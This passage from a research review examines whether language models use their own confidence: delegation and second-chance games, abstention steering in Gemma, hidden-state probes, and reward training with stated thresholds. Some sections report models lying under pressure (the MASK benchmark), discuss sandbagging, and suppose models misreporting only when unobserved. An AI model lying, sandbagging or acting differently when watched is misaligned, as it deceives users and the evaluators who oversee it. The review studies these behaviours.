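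The most capable models' choices followed the hidden number closely, with a ranking accuracy of about 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale like AUROC's. In the best of these models, one stated probability predicted the other replies over 90% as well as all the remaining replies combined did. The weaker models' choices followed the hidden number only loosely and also changed with the wording. A weaker model often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to take the same action when the prompt stated a probability threshold, even though the best decision was the same in both versions. The strongest models' choices changed little with the wording and came closest to matching the threshold in the prompt.

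Some of the disagreement about whether models' choices follow their confidence may come from testing models of different ability, but that can't explain all of it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing strategic games earned less than they would have by responding optimally to their own stated beliefs. And a model that uses its beliefs about a patient coherently may still be bad at judging whether its own code will run.

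### The Delegate Game

A model's stated probability may also reflect what people usually write in such sentences. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested models' self-knowledge without asking for a number. The idea comes from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can learn to skip a trial when they are unsure.

In the Delegate Game, the model first answers a set of questions alone, which gives its baseline. The prompt for the game then shows it 50 earlier questions and how an invented teammate did on them. Finally, the model gets new questions and either answers each one or hands it to the teammate, to maximise the number the team gets right.

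The teammate's accuracy sets the threshold for answering, as the abstention reward did in the earlier scoring rule. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 40%.

A model might decide whether to answer based only on how hard a question looks, for example by handing over long questions full of symbols. Ackerman controlled for this with each question's subject, answer type, length, share of non-letter characters, and human difficulty ratings where they existed. For models that returned token probabilities, he also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. He then calculated the partial correlation between whether the model had been right at baseline and whether it chose to answer in the game. This is the correlation that remains after removing what the control variables can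 predict.

Many models showed a significant but small effect. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the largest partial correlation was 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the remaining variation. Newer models generally did better, though few showed an effect on all four sets.

A low partial correlation could also mean that the model's internal signal was poor, so Ackerman replaced correctness with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model had spread its token probabilities over the options at baseline. This tests whether a model used the uncertainty it had, even if that uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. With entropy, the partial correlations reached nearly 0.5. He could do this only for multiple-choice questions and models whose token probabilities were available.

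The team scores were less impressive than the correlations. A team should beat both its members if the model hands over the right questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team scored substantially lower than its better member would have alone.

Some models were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. Delegating everything would then have been best, and a model needs no self-knowledge to see that, so the reluctance looks more like a fixed habit or a misapplied rule than missing information. OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer questions themselves. Several models also misread surface cues, delegating questions with numerical answers more often although they had done better than average on those at baseline.

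Ackerman compared the game with two simpler methods. When he asked the models directly how confident they were, their answers were mostly more closely related to surface difficulty, and less closely to entropy, than their choices in the game were. Choices also depended more on general difficulty in a version with no teammate, where the model gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one and could pass. This version closely resembles the penalty prompts in the previous section, so some of the good choices there may also reflect which questions look hard.

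### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, which is different from recognizing that an answer is shaky. The model is given a question from the baseline test again, told that its earlier answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. It isn't shown the earlier answer, which may actually have been right. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then give a different answer. Reliably avoiding an answer takes as much information as finding it, as it does for patients who score below chance.

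A model might also change its answer only because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this by telling the model that its earlier response had been lost in transmission and asking it to choose again. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers under this neutral prompt and 50% in the game. The difference is 30 points out of a possible 80, so it scores 0.375. The best models scored about 0.5, and many scored much lower.

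Even if a model changes more of its answers, it could be guessing at random, picking implausible options, or adding noise to its choices. Random guessing would leave it no better than chance on questions it first got wrong, but nearly all the models beat chance there. A model that picks implausible options would rarely choose the one it had ranked second at baseline, but most models chose it more often than chance. Added noise would spread the token probabilities more evenly, and several models did show that. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

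These weren't the models that did best at delegating, so the two abilities seem partly separate. The models were also more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of, whereas a person would probably find it easier to avoid an answer she was sure she would have given.

### When a statement changes under pressure

None of these comparisons is designed to detect a model that misreports on purpose. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass their tests by keeping its reports consistent with its choices. The earlier test with the rival system could detect such a model, because that test changes only what the model stands to gain from its report.

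*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for factual claims. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer, for instance by asking for material that would look better with a false figure. In separate prompts, the researchers ask neutrally about the same fact three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model converts each reply into a definite claim, and a program compares the claims.

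Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true, so a confident error is not in itself a lie. In the railway station example, a model that answers 1884 both under pressure and to every neutral question is wrong but honest. If it says 1879 when asked neutrally and 1884 in an advertisement for the town's anniversary, it is lying by this measure. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays on three attempts. Under these rules it would count as having no belief, so none of the three answers could be a lie.

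The rate of lying ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The benchmark's scoring may account for some of the correlation with honesty, because a model without a consistent belief cannot be scored as lying, and smaller models had consistent beliefs less often.

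Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role it had been playing, whether its reply had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benchmark identifies real lies. But in the follow-up question the model judges a finished statement, much as it does in P(True), and the model might reject a false statement no matter who had written it.

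The results show that these models often had the right information and stated something else, so a lack of information can't explain those cases. They are weaker evidence about motive, because the pressure often comes from an instruction or an assigned role, and the researchers built the intent to mislead into the examples without checking for it separately. A model that writes a false press release, for example, may only be doing what the prompt asks.

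Later work shows how much this behaviour varies. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for the coding model CWM and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2% by changing the model's activations as it wrote. Changing activations in this way is unlikely to teach a model the poverty rate, so the higher score is further evidence that the model already had the information.

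A MASK score may not carry over to other kinds of deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 to be significant, and winning takes skill as well as a willingness to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a later benchmark, Liar's Bench, which collects honest and deceptive replies from six kinds of situation to test methods of detecting lies.

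MASK tests what models say about the world, not about their own limits. The contracts in Barkan and colleagues' study give a little indirect evidence about whether models deliberately exaggerate their confidence. If the models had privately known which jobs they would fail and had exaggerated only to look capable, they could have stated high likelihoods of success and still declined the bad contracts. Instead, they accepted many of them and lost money.

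Researchers also worry about the opposite kind of misreporting, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence would make it harder for a model to hit the score it was aiming for. Suppose a model wants to get 50 of 100 questions right and believes it can answer 90% of them, but can really answer only 60%. It would make a real attempt at about 56 questions, expecting 50 right answers, and get only about 33. They think current models would miss a target score by enough for evaluators to notice, but a better-calibrated model would come closer.

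## Whether confidence inside the model drives abstention

Flat abstention rates could mean that a model lacks the relevant information or that it has the information but doesn't use it, so some researchers look for the information inside the model. If they find it, they still have to show that it affects the decision to answer.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. In half of the 1,200 cases, it didn't. The model said "YES" every time, so it was right exactly half the time, and its replies didn't distinguish the conclusions that followed from those that didn't.

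The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict whether the conclusion followed. The probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, or activations. It separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96 on kinds of argument that were absent from its training.

Most of this information had reached the model's output. The gap between its scores for "YES" and "NO" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the score for "YES" was always higher. On average, the gap was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change. Subtracting a constant from the gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the scores by about the same amount and had almost the same effect.

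The model was judging an argument here, not its own reliability, but a similar fault could explain flat abstention rates. A penalty that lowered a model's preference for answering by two standard deviations would change hardly any replies if that preference started 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the model would abstain. This would be true even if the preference was always weaker for doubtful answers.

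### GPT-4o with and without the option to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested whether confidence affects abstention. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test and gave models the same 1,000 questions under different instructions.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. As one measure of its confidence, the researchers recorded the token probability of each option it chose, after flattening the probabilities by an amount fitted to a separate 1,000 questions. They also showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model could not abstain in this phase, so a decision to abstain could not have influenced either measure.

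The second phase added a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions, and did so more often when its confidence in the first phase was lower. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to these choices and found that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

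They compared confidence with other possible causes of abstention: the question's difficulty, its topic, and whether Wikipedia had closely related text. In a statistical model that included all of these, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any of the others.

Surprisingly, difficulty barely predicted abstention. The researchers measured difficulty by running GPT-4o 20 times on each question, with the options in different orders, and counting how often it was right. That count is close to the model's own chance of being right, which should determine whether it answers. But on a scale of fit from 0 to 1, difficulty scored 0.019 by itself, while confidence scored 0.106. GPT-4o's abstentions depended more on how sure the model was than on how likely it was to be right.

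### Adding confidence to the activations

These correlations don't show that confidence causes abstention, since something else in the model could produce both. Ackerman's games, which relate choices to token probabilities, have the same limitation. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore used activation steering on an open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers, called activations. To steer the model, a researcher averages the activations over one kind of case and subtracts their average over a contrasting kind. Adding the resulting direction to the activations for a new prompt pushes them towards the first kind of case, and subtracting it pushes them towards the second.

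The researchers chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining for the first group, and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly for the second. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then steered the model on 500 other questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over a band of middle layers, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Something in these activations therefore affects whether Gemma abstains.

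Steering might change Gemma's confidence or how confident it must be before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate these two routes. For each route, the method estimates how much steering changes an intermediate quantity and how much that quantity changes abstention, then multiplies the two estimates.

One unit of steering raised their measure of confidence by 0.11, and a full unit of confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying these gives a fall of about 0.55, compared with a total effect of 0.82, so they attribute 67.1% of the effect to confidence. By the same method, they attribute 26.2% to a change in policy, meaning a change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. The remaining direct effect was 0.32, or 39% of the total. The shares add up to more than 100% because effects on log-odds don't simply add,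 so they aren't parts of a whole.

The share attributed to confidence was also likely to be large whatever the steering did. The researchers measured the change in confidence as the rise in the probability of the best real option minus the rise in the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstention option was more probable than the best real option. The analysis therefore explains Gemma's decision by a change in the quantity that determines it. Steering that only made the abstention option less attractive would also have appeared to work through confidence.

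The steering direction has a related problem, because the researchers chose the two groups of questions by the margin between Gemma's best answer and the abstention option. The abstention option had an average probability of 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group, so the direction may partly encode abstaining itself, or even the number 5, which was always the abstention option.

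Kumaran and colleagues built the direction this way because standard practice is to derive a direction from the setting where it will be used. A useful check would be to build it from activations from the first phase, which had no abstention option, and see whether it still changes abstention. Another would be to give the abstention option a different number.

One of the researchers' own results makes these checks more important. Gemma's activations in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline in the second, even after they accounted for both measures of confidence. The remaining signal had an AUROC of 0.77, and they could not explain it by difficulty or topic. So the activations contain something besides measured confidence that is related to abstaining, and the steering direction might include it.

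### Thresholds written into the prompt

In the fourth phase, the prompt instructed the model to silently estimate the chance that its answer was right. If this chance was above a stated threshold, the model was to give the answer. Otherwise, it was to choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it declined, and had about as strong an effect as the threshold. The model therefore seems to have used both, but it combined them badly. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

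threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%. If the prompt told GPT-4o to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure, it would still decline more than half of the questions on which its confidence was 80%. At 60% confidence, the balance point was a threshold of only about 10%.

GPT-4o seems to have misapplied the rule and been far too cautious. But the formula uses the researchers' adjusted measure of confidence, and GPT-4o may have compared a different estimate with the threshold. At 80% confidence, DeepSeek's balance point was a threshold of about 76%, much closer to the instruction, although its choices followed the rule only loosely.

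With the same prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect on its choices. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, abstention rose steeply with the threshold, and confidence helped predict which questions Gemma declined.

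Choosing the prompt this way made Gemma almost certain to respond to the threshold, but it did not guarantee that the response would depend on confidence. With only the first prompt, however, Gemma would have seemed as unresponsive to thresholds as the models in RiskEval were to penalties.

Unlike the other models in the study, Llama 3.1 70B rarely abstained. It did so on only 4% of questions in the second phase, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. The finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstain often enough to measure. It is little evidence about models that rarely abstain, which are the hardest to explain.

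### How well the models chose what to decline

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions in the second phase, but this improved its accuracy on the questions it answered very little. It got 30.0% of all the questions right and 13.4% wrong, so 69.1% of its answers were right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

We can estimate how much better it could have done by declining the questions on which its confidence was lowest. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence. If confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, the distance between them is

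d′ = √2 × z(0.90) ≈ 1.81

GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the questions. With this d′, a cut-off that keeps 43.4% of the answers would keep about 64% of the right ones and 7% of the wrong ones. Since 63.7% of the forced answers were right, the model would answer 40.8% of all questions correctly and 2.6% wrongly. Its accuracy on the answers it kept would be 40.8/43.4, or about 94%.

That figure is probably too high, because the AUROC of 0.90 comes from the separate questions the researchers used to adjust the probabilities. On the 1,000 test questions, the AUROC was only 0.746, which gives a d′ of 0.94. The same calculation then keeps 56% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 82%.

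The table gives the same estimate for the other models, using the AUROC for the test questions. The accuracy of the answers each model gave is calculated from its shares of right and wrong answers, because the article's percentages for Gemma and Qwen do not match those shares.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 64% | 55% | 68% | 66% |
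| Abstained when allowed to | 57% | 27% | 82% | 44% |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 69% | 57% | 77% | 71% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Estimated accuracy if confidence alone decided | 82% | 60% | 86% | 78% |

The models achieved about 30% to 50% of the improvement that their own token probabilities would have allowed. When it could abstain, GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions it would have got right and 37% of those it would have got wrong, a d′ of only 0.26. A signal with an AUROC of about 0.57 would have separated the two groups equally well.

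The estimate has several weaknesses. Real confidence values don't follow neat bell curves, so the attainable accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower. The second-phase prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model that believed the warning had to judge whether the right answer was listed at all, which is different from judging how sure it was of the best option.

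Some answers also changed between the phases. In the second phase, GPT-4o's original choice was still its most probable real answer in 82.0% of cases, so in the other 18% a right answer could have become wrong, or the reverse. These changes could explain the whole gap between 69% and 82%, but this is unlikely, because about one in eight of the answers it gave would have to have changed from right to wrong, with none changing the other way.

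The models' own ratings may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o's ratings of its answers separated right from wrong barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55). Yet they predicted its abstentions about as well as its token probabilities did, and the two together predicted them better than either alone. So GPT-4o's abstentions seem to have depended partly on its ratings, even though its token probabilities were a better indicator of whether it was right.

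The researchers trained a probe on Gemma's activations from just before it answered, to predict whether the answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was only 0.59, slightly below that of Gemma's token probabilities, and its output did not help predict abstention beyond what the two measures of confidence already predicted. Gemma's main problem on these questions may therefore have been too little information about whether its answers were right, whereas GPT-4o had useful information and made little use of it.

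### Reading correctness from hidden states

Other researchers have predicted errors more successfully from activations, which they often call hidden states. In 2025, Orgad and colleagues reported that information about truthfulness is concentrated in particular tokens, and that a model can encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. Later systems use much more of the model's activity.

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, introduced Gnosis, which estimates the probability that a language model's answer is right. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and leaves the language model unchanged. It reads the final layer's activations for the whole question and answer, along with the attention maps, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token.

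For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics and 0.87 on trivia. On the same trivia questions, the average token probability scored only 0.63. A simpler probe scored 0.71, which suggests that the score depends heavily on how a researcher reads the activations, so a weak probe result, like Gemma's 0.59, may underestimate the information inside a model.

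But a probe can predict errors well without detecting self-knowledge. It is trained on thousands of graded answers, so it could learn that answers about obscure footballers are usually wrong. It would then need only the topic of the question, which the activations are bound to contain. The language model was never given those grades and may have no way to connect the topic with its own chance of failing.

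Two of the Gnosis results support this worry. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the trivia answers without access to the Qwen model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.90, slightly better than Gnosis. And a version of Gnosis trained only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.84 when judging two larger Qwen models, compared with 0.89 and 0.86 for versions trained on those models. Much of what it had learned therefore wasn't specific to the model that gave the answer.

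Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained two kinds of probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One used the model's own activations after the question, and the other used a different model's activations for the same question. The second probe can learn which questions are hard, but it has no access to anything private to the model whose answers it predicts.

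Across full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because the models usually succeeded and failed on the same questions. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. So the researchers repeated the test on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They kept the original probes, because a probe retrained on these questions could learn to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

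On factual questions, the model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage, which grew in the deeper layers. This fits the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that each of two models was slightly better at predicting its own successes. There was no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because the same things usually make a problem hard for different models.

The advantage on factual questions is real but tiny. The differences that Ashuach and colleagues report for TriviaQA imply that the probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.61, even at the best layer. The test cases are difficult by design, but they are the only ones in which private information can be separated from shared difficulty. The probes kept much of their accuracy on factual questions when the researchers reduced the questions to their names and nouns, which suggests that the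 probes relied heavily on how familiar those names were.

A probe applied to a finished answer can also pick up the answer's surface features. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions and tried to predict which were correct from ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. For a model with 4 billion parameters, these features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95 under strict grading, while a probe of the model's activations reached 0.82. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many errors from the text alone.

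Their yes-or-no tasks avoid this problem because every answer has the same form. To check whether the probe depended on the logic, they removed the premises and left only the conclusion. The overall AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.82. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but in swapped roles, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.59, which suggests that the model had worked out much of the logic in those cases.

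They also used a maze task in which true and false answers were both just coordinates. On long paths, which the small model couldn't follow, the probe's AUROC was 0.58, close to chance. On short paths it was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output scores. The probe therefore did not find a strong signal where there was probably none.

These controls can show that information is present, and sometimes that it is specific to the model, but not that the model uses it. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but Kumaran and colleagues did not choose theirs by its ability to predict errors. A stronger experiment would combine the two methods. Using prompts without an abstention option, the researcher would first find a direction that predicts a model's errors better than another model's activations can. The researcher would then remove that direction from the activations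 while the model decides whether to answer. If the model had been relying on that information, it would become worse at choosing which questions to decline, even if it declined just as many.

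## Whether stated points motivate a model, and what training with rewards adds

Money could motivate the students in Ehrlinger and colleagues' experiment, but a language model told that "a wrong answer loses 9 points" loses nothing by answering wrongly. The points in the penalty experiments existed only as words in a prompt and as a total that the researchers calculated afterwards. A model might therefore keep answering under a 100-point penalty because it has no reason to avoid the penalty, even if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful.

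### Points that are only text

This objection weakens flat results much more than positive ones. Suppose a model declines more questions as the penalty rises, and the answers it keeps are more accurate than a random selection of the same size. It may have been following an instruction or imitating a careful exam candidate, but it still needed some information to choose which questions to decline. A flat result might come from ignorance, indifference to the points or poor instruction-following, and the abstention rate is the same in each case.

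There are also good reasons to think that stated points can motivate a model. Developers train chat models to pursue whatever goal a prompt sets, and most of those goals bring the model nothing. For example, a model playing chess in a chat window tends to choose moves that help it win. In the box task, GPT-4o refused nearly every gamble that lost points on average and took nearly every one that gained them. The four large models tested on SimpleQA mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose. This behavior is enough to count as "trying" in Harding and Sharadin's sense.

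Other models hardly respond to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models questions from GSM8K, MedQA and GPQA with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points, plus a control without a penalty. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner were sometimes among those least responsive to the penalties.

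Mohamadi and colleagues call this an ingrained behaviour rather than a missing capability, which corresponds to a fixed habit. As in RiskEval, missing information alone is a poor explanation. But the experiment can't distinguish a habit of answering from indifference to points because, unlike the box task, it didn't offer a second choice with the same points. Moon gave two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, prompts that stated a threshold. Both responded clearly to it when the prompt also supplied the probability of being right, but it barely changed how often they declined to give their own answers. Indifference remains possible for a model tested only on the questions.

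### Prompts that look like tests

A prompt that lists the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions looks like a test. A model may have learned from its training what testers usually want and respond to that instead of to the points. Psychologists have a similar problem with volunteers who guess the purpose of an experiment and try to be helpful.

Stating points in a prompt could make a model answer more or abstain more. Most tests in a model's training data reward answering every question, so a test-like prompt might encourage it to do the same. A prompt that dwells on severe penalties might lead the model to infer that the tester wants caution and to abstain more, without comparing any estimate with a threshold. Abstention would then rise with the penalty, much as it would if the model followed the scoring rule.

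A model can't learn which of its answers are wrong just by recognising a test, so a gain in accuracy at matched coverage is still evidence that it has information about its errors. But the result may reveal little about ordinary use, because a model that declines doubtful questions in an exam might answer them for a user. Recognising a test matters even more for deliberate misreporting, since a model that misstates its limits for some purpose might do so only when it believes nobody is testing it.

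An experimenter could check for this by varying the stakes and the test-like features separately. For example, one prompt could set an exam with a 9-point penalty, and another could come from a pharmacist who says a wrong dose would be far worse than no answer. If abstention rises only in the exam, the model is probably responding to the format. None of the penalty experiments described earlier was designed to make this comparison.

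### Turning the points into a reward

Training can make the points affect a model's behavior whether or not the model wants anything. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The program can use the same scoring rule as the prompts, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. If the prompt states a different t each time, one model could in principle learn to follow any threshold.

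Mohamadi and colleagues first tried a simpler method, which they call reinforced hesitation, training a separate copy of a model for each penalty. In their first task, the model had to work out which characters in a logic puzzle were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, a small Qwen model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

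About 80 steps into training, the copy with a penalty of 10 was declining 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 it was declining only 10% of them, but still more than 95% of the harder ones, so it had evidently not lost the ability to solve the easier puzzles.

The researchers then trained a larger Qwen model on competition-style mathematics. The figures below for correct answers and declined questions are calculated from the rates they report.

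| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by about five percentage points and right answers by only one. Declining 6% of the questions at random would have removed mostly right answers. If the copies would otherwise have given the same answers as the one trained without a penalty, about 16% of the answers withheld at a penalty of 1 were right, and about 75% of those withheld at a penalty of 10. Both figures are below the thresholds for those penalties (50% and 91%), so declining these questions was the right decision on average.

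Each of these copies learned one level of caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with penalties between 0 and 10 stated in the prompt, its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with a 34-point difference across the separate copies. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the others, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training.

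### Why stated thresholds were hard to learn

Jiayun Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the box task, had tried the full version under the name explicit risk thresholding. They picked t at random for each training prompt, stated it in the prompt and used the reward given above. The trained model's error rate hardly changed with t, which they attributed to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

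*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a detail of GRPO, the training algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO collects a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

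Suppose a group has eight responses, of which six are abstentions and two are wrong answers. The table shows the values for an abstention and a wrong answer at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 / −1 | 0 / −9 |
| After subtracting the average | +0.25 / −0.75 | +2.25 / −6.75 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.58 / −1.73 |

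The division erases the difference between the thresholds. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, and a group with one kind gives no signal. Only groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can preserve the effect of t, and He and colleagues found these were rare and became rarer during training. So the model had almost no incentive to treat a 90% threshold differently from a 50% one, even though the prompt stated the threshold and the scoring rule was correct.

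Removing the division exposed a second problem. The penalty is 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at 99%, so prompts with high thresholds can dominate the training and make it unstable. They multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)<sup>b</sup>, which shrinks the rewards at high thresholds without changing when answering is the better choice. They raised b steadily from 0 to 1, so the signal from high thresholds was strong early in training and weaker later.

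Further runs support this account. When the researchers put the division back, the abstention curves for different thresholds nearly overlapped. Doubling the group size to 16 in the original method didn't separate them either. But removing the division was not enough by itself, because the curves also nearly overlapped when b was 1 from the start. The division may not explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result, since they used a variant of GRPO without it for their logic puzzles and may have done the same for mathematics.

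The revised method worked on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The behaviour of models trained with the original method or a fixed penalty barely changed. On competition mathematics, He and colleagues raised the threshold in steps of one percentage point. Abstention rose steadily up to a threshold of 95%, although training had only gone up to 90%, and wrong answers fell much faster than right ones. The researchers ran each training set-up only once, so the exact numbers might differ in another run.

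The success suggests that Jiayun Wu and colleagues' earlier result was flat because the training procedure discarded the incentive before it reached the model, rather than because a single model can't learn to follow stated thresholds. A failed attempt to train an ability is therefore weak evidence that the model can't have it.

### Following a threshold without picking out errors

Model B in the earlier example followed every threshold correctly with no information about individual questions. The trained model might be doing something similar, using one estimate for each kind of question. The numbers that He and colleagues report allow a rough check on their larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. At each threshold t, they give 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and they average the score over ten thresholds from 0% to 90%.

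The third column below is calculated for an imaginary model whose only information is its average accuracy on each benchmark. It answers every question when that average is above the threshold and declines them all otherwise. The last column shows the score for withholding every wrong answer and no correct ones.

| Benchmark | Accuracy when it had to answer | Score knowing only the average | Trained model's score | Score with perfect selection |
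|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95% | 0.498 | 0.504 | 0.521 |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.432 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 77% | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 0.256 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| GPQA | 47% | 0.135 | 0.112 | 0.259 |
| AIME | 27% | 0.052 | 0.091 | 0.150 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20% | 0.030 | −0.015 | 0.110 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 8% | 0.008 | −0.132 | 0.046 |

The trained model clearly beat the imaginary one only on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The two were almost equal on four other benchmarks, and the trained model scored lower on the remaining three. Much of the overall rise in accuracy could therefore come from the model declining whole categories of hard questions.

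The comparison is harsh on the trained model in one way, because nobody told it its average on each benchmark. A model that ranks its answers well but is overconfident, like Model D, can also score badly. Still, the result on SimpleQA Verified suggests that the trained model ranked its answers poorly on that benchmark. The reported shortfalls from the stated thresholds imply that about 9% of the answers it gave were right on average, compared with 8% when it had to answer every question. It declined more questions than a model trained only for accuracy, but it seems to have withheld right answers at nearly the same rate as wrong ones. He and colleagues note that errors on such benchmarks more often come from missing facts, which makes it harder to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. On a mathematics problem, the model writes out its working before it decides whether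 to answer, so it may notice that an attempt has gone wrong.

### Rewards for stated confidence

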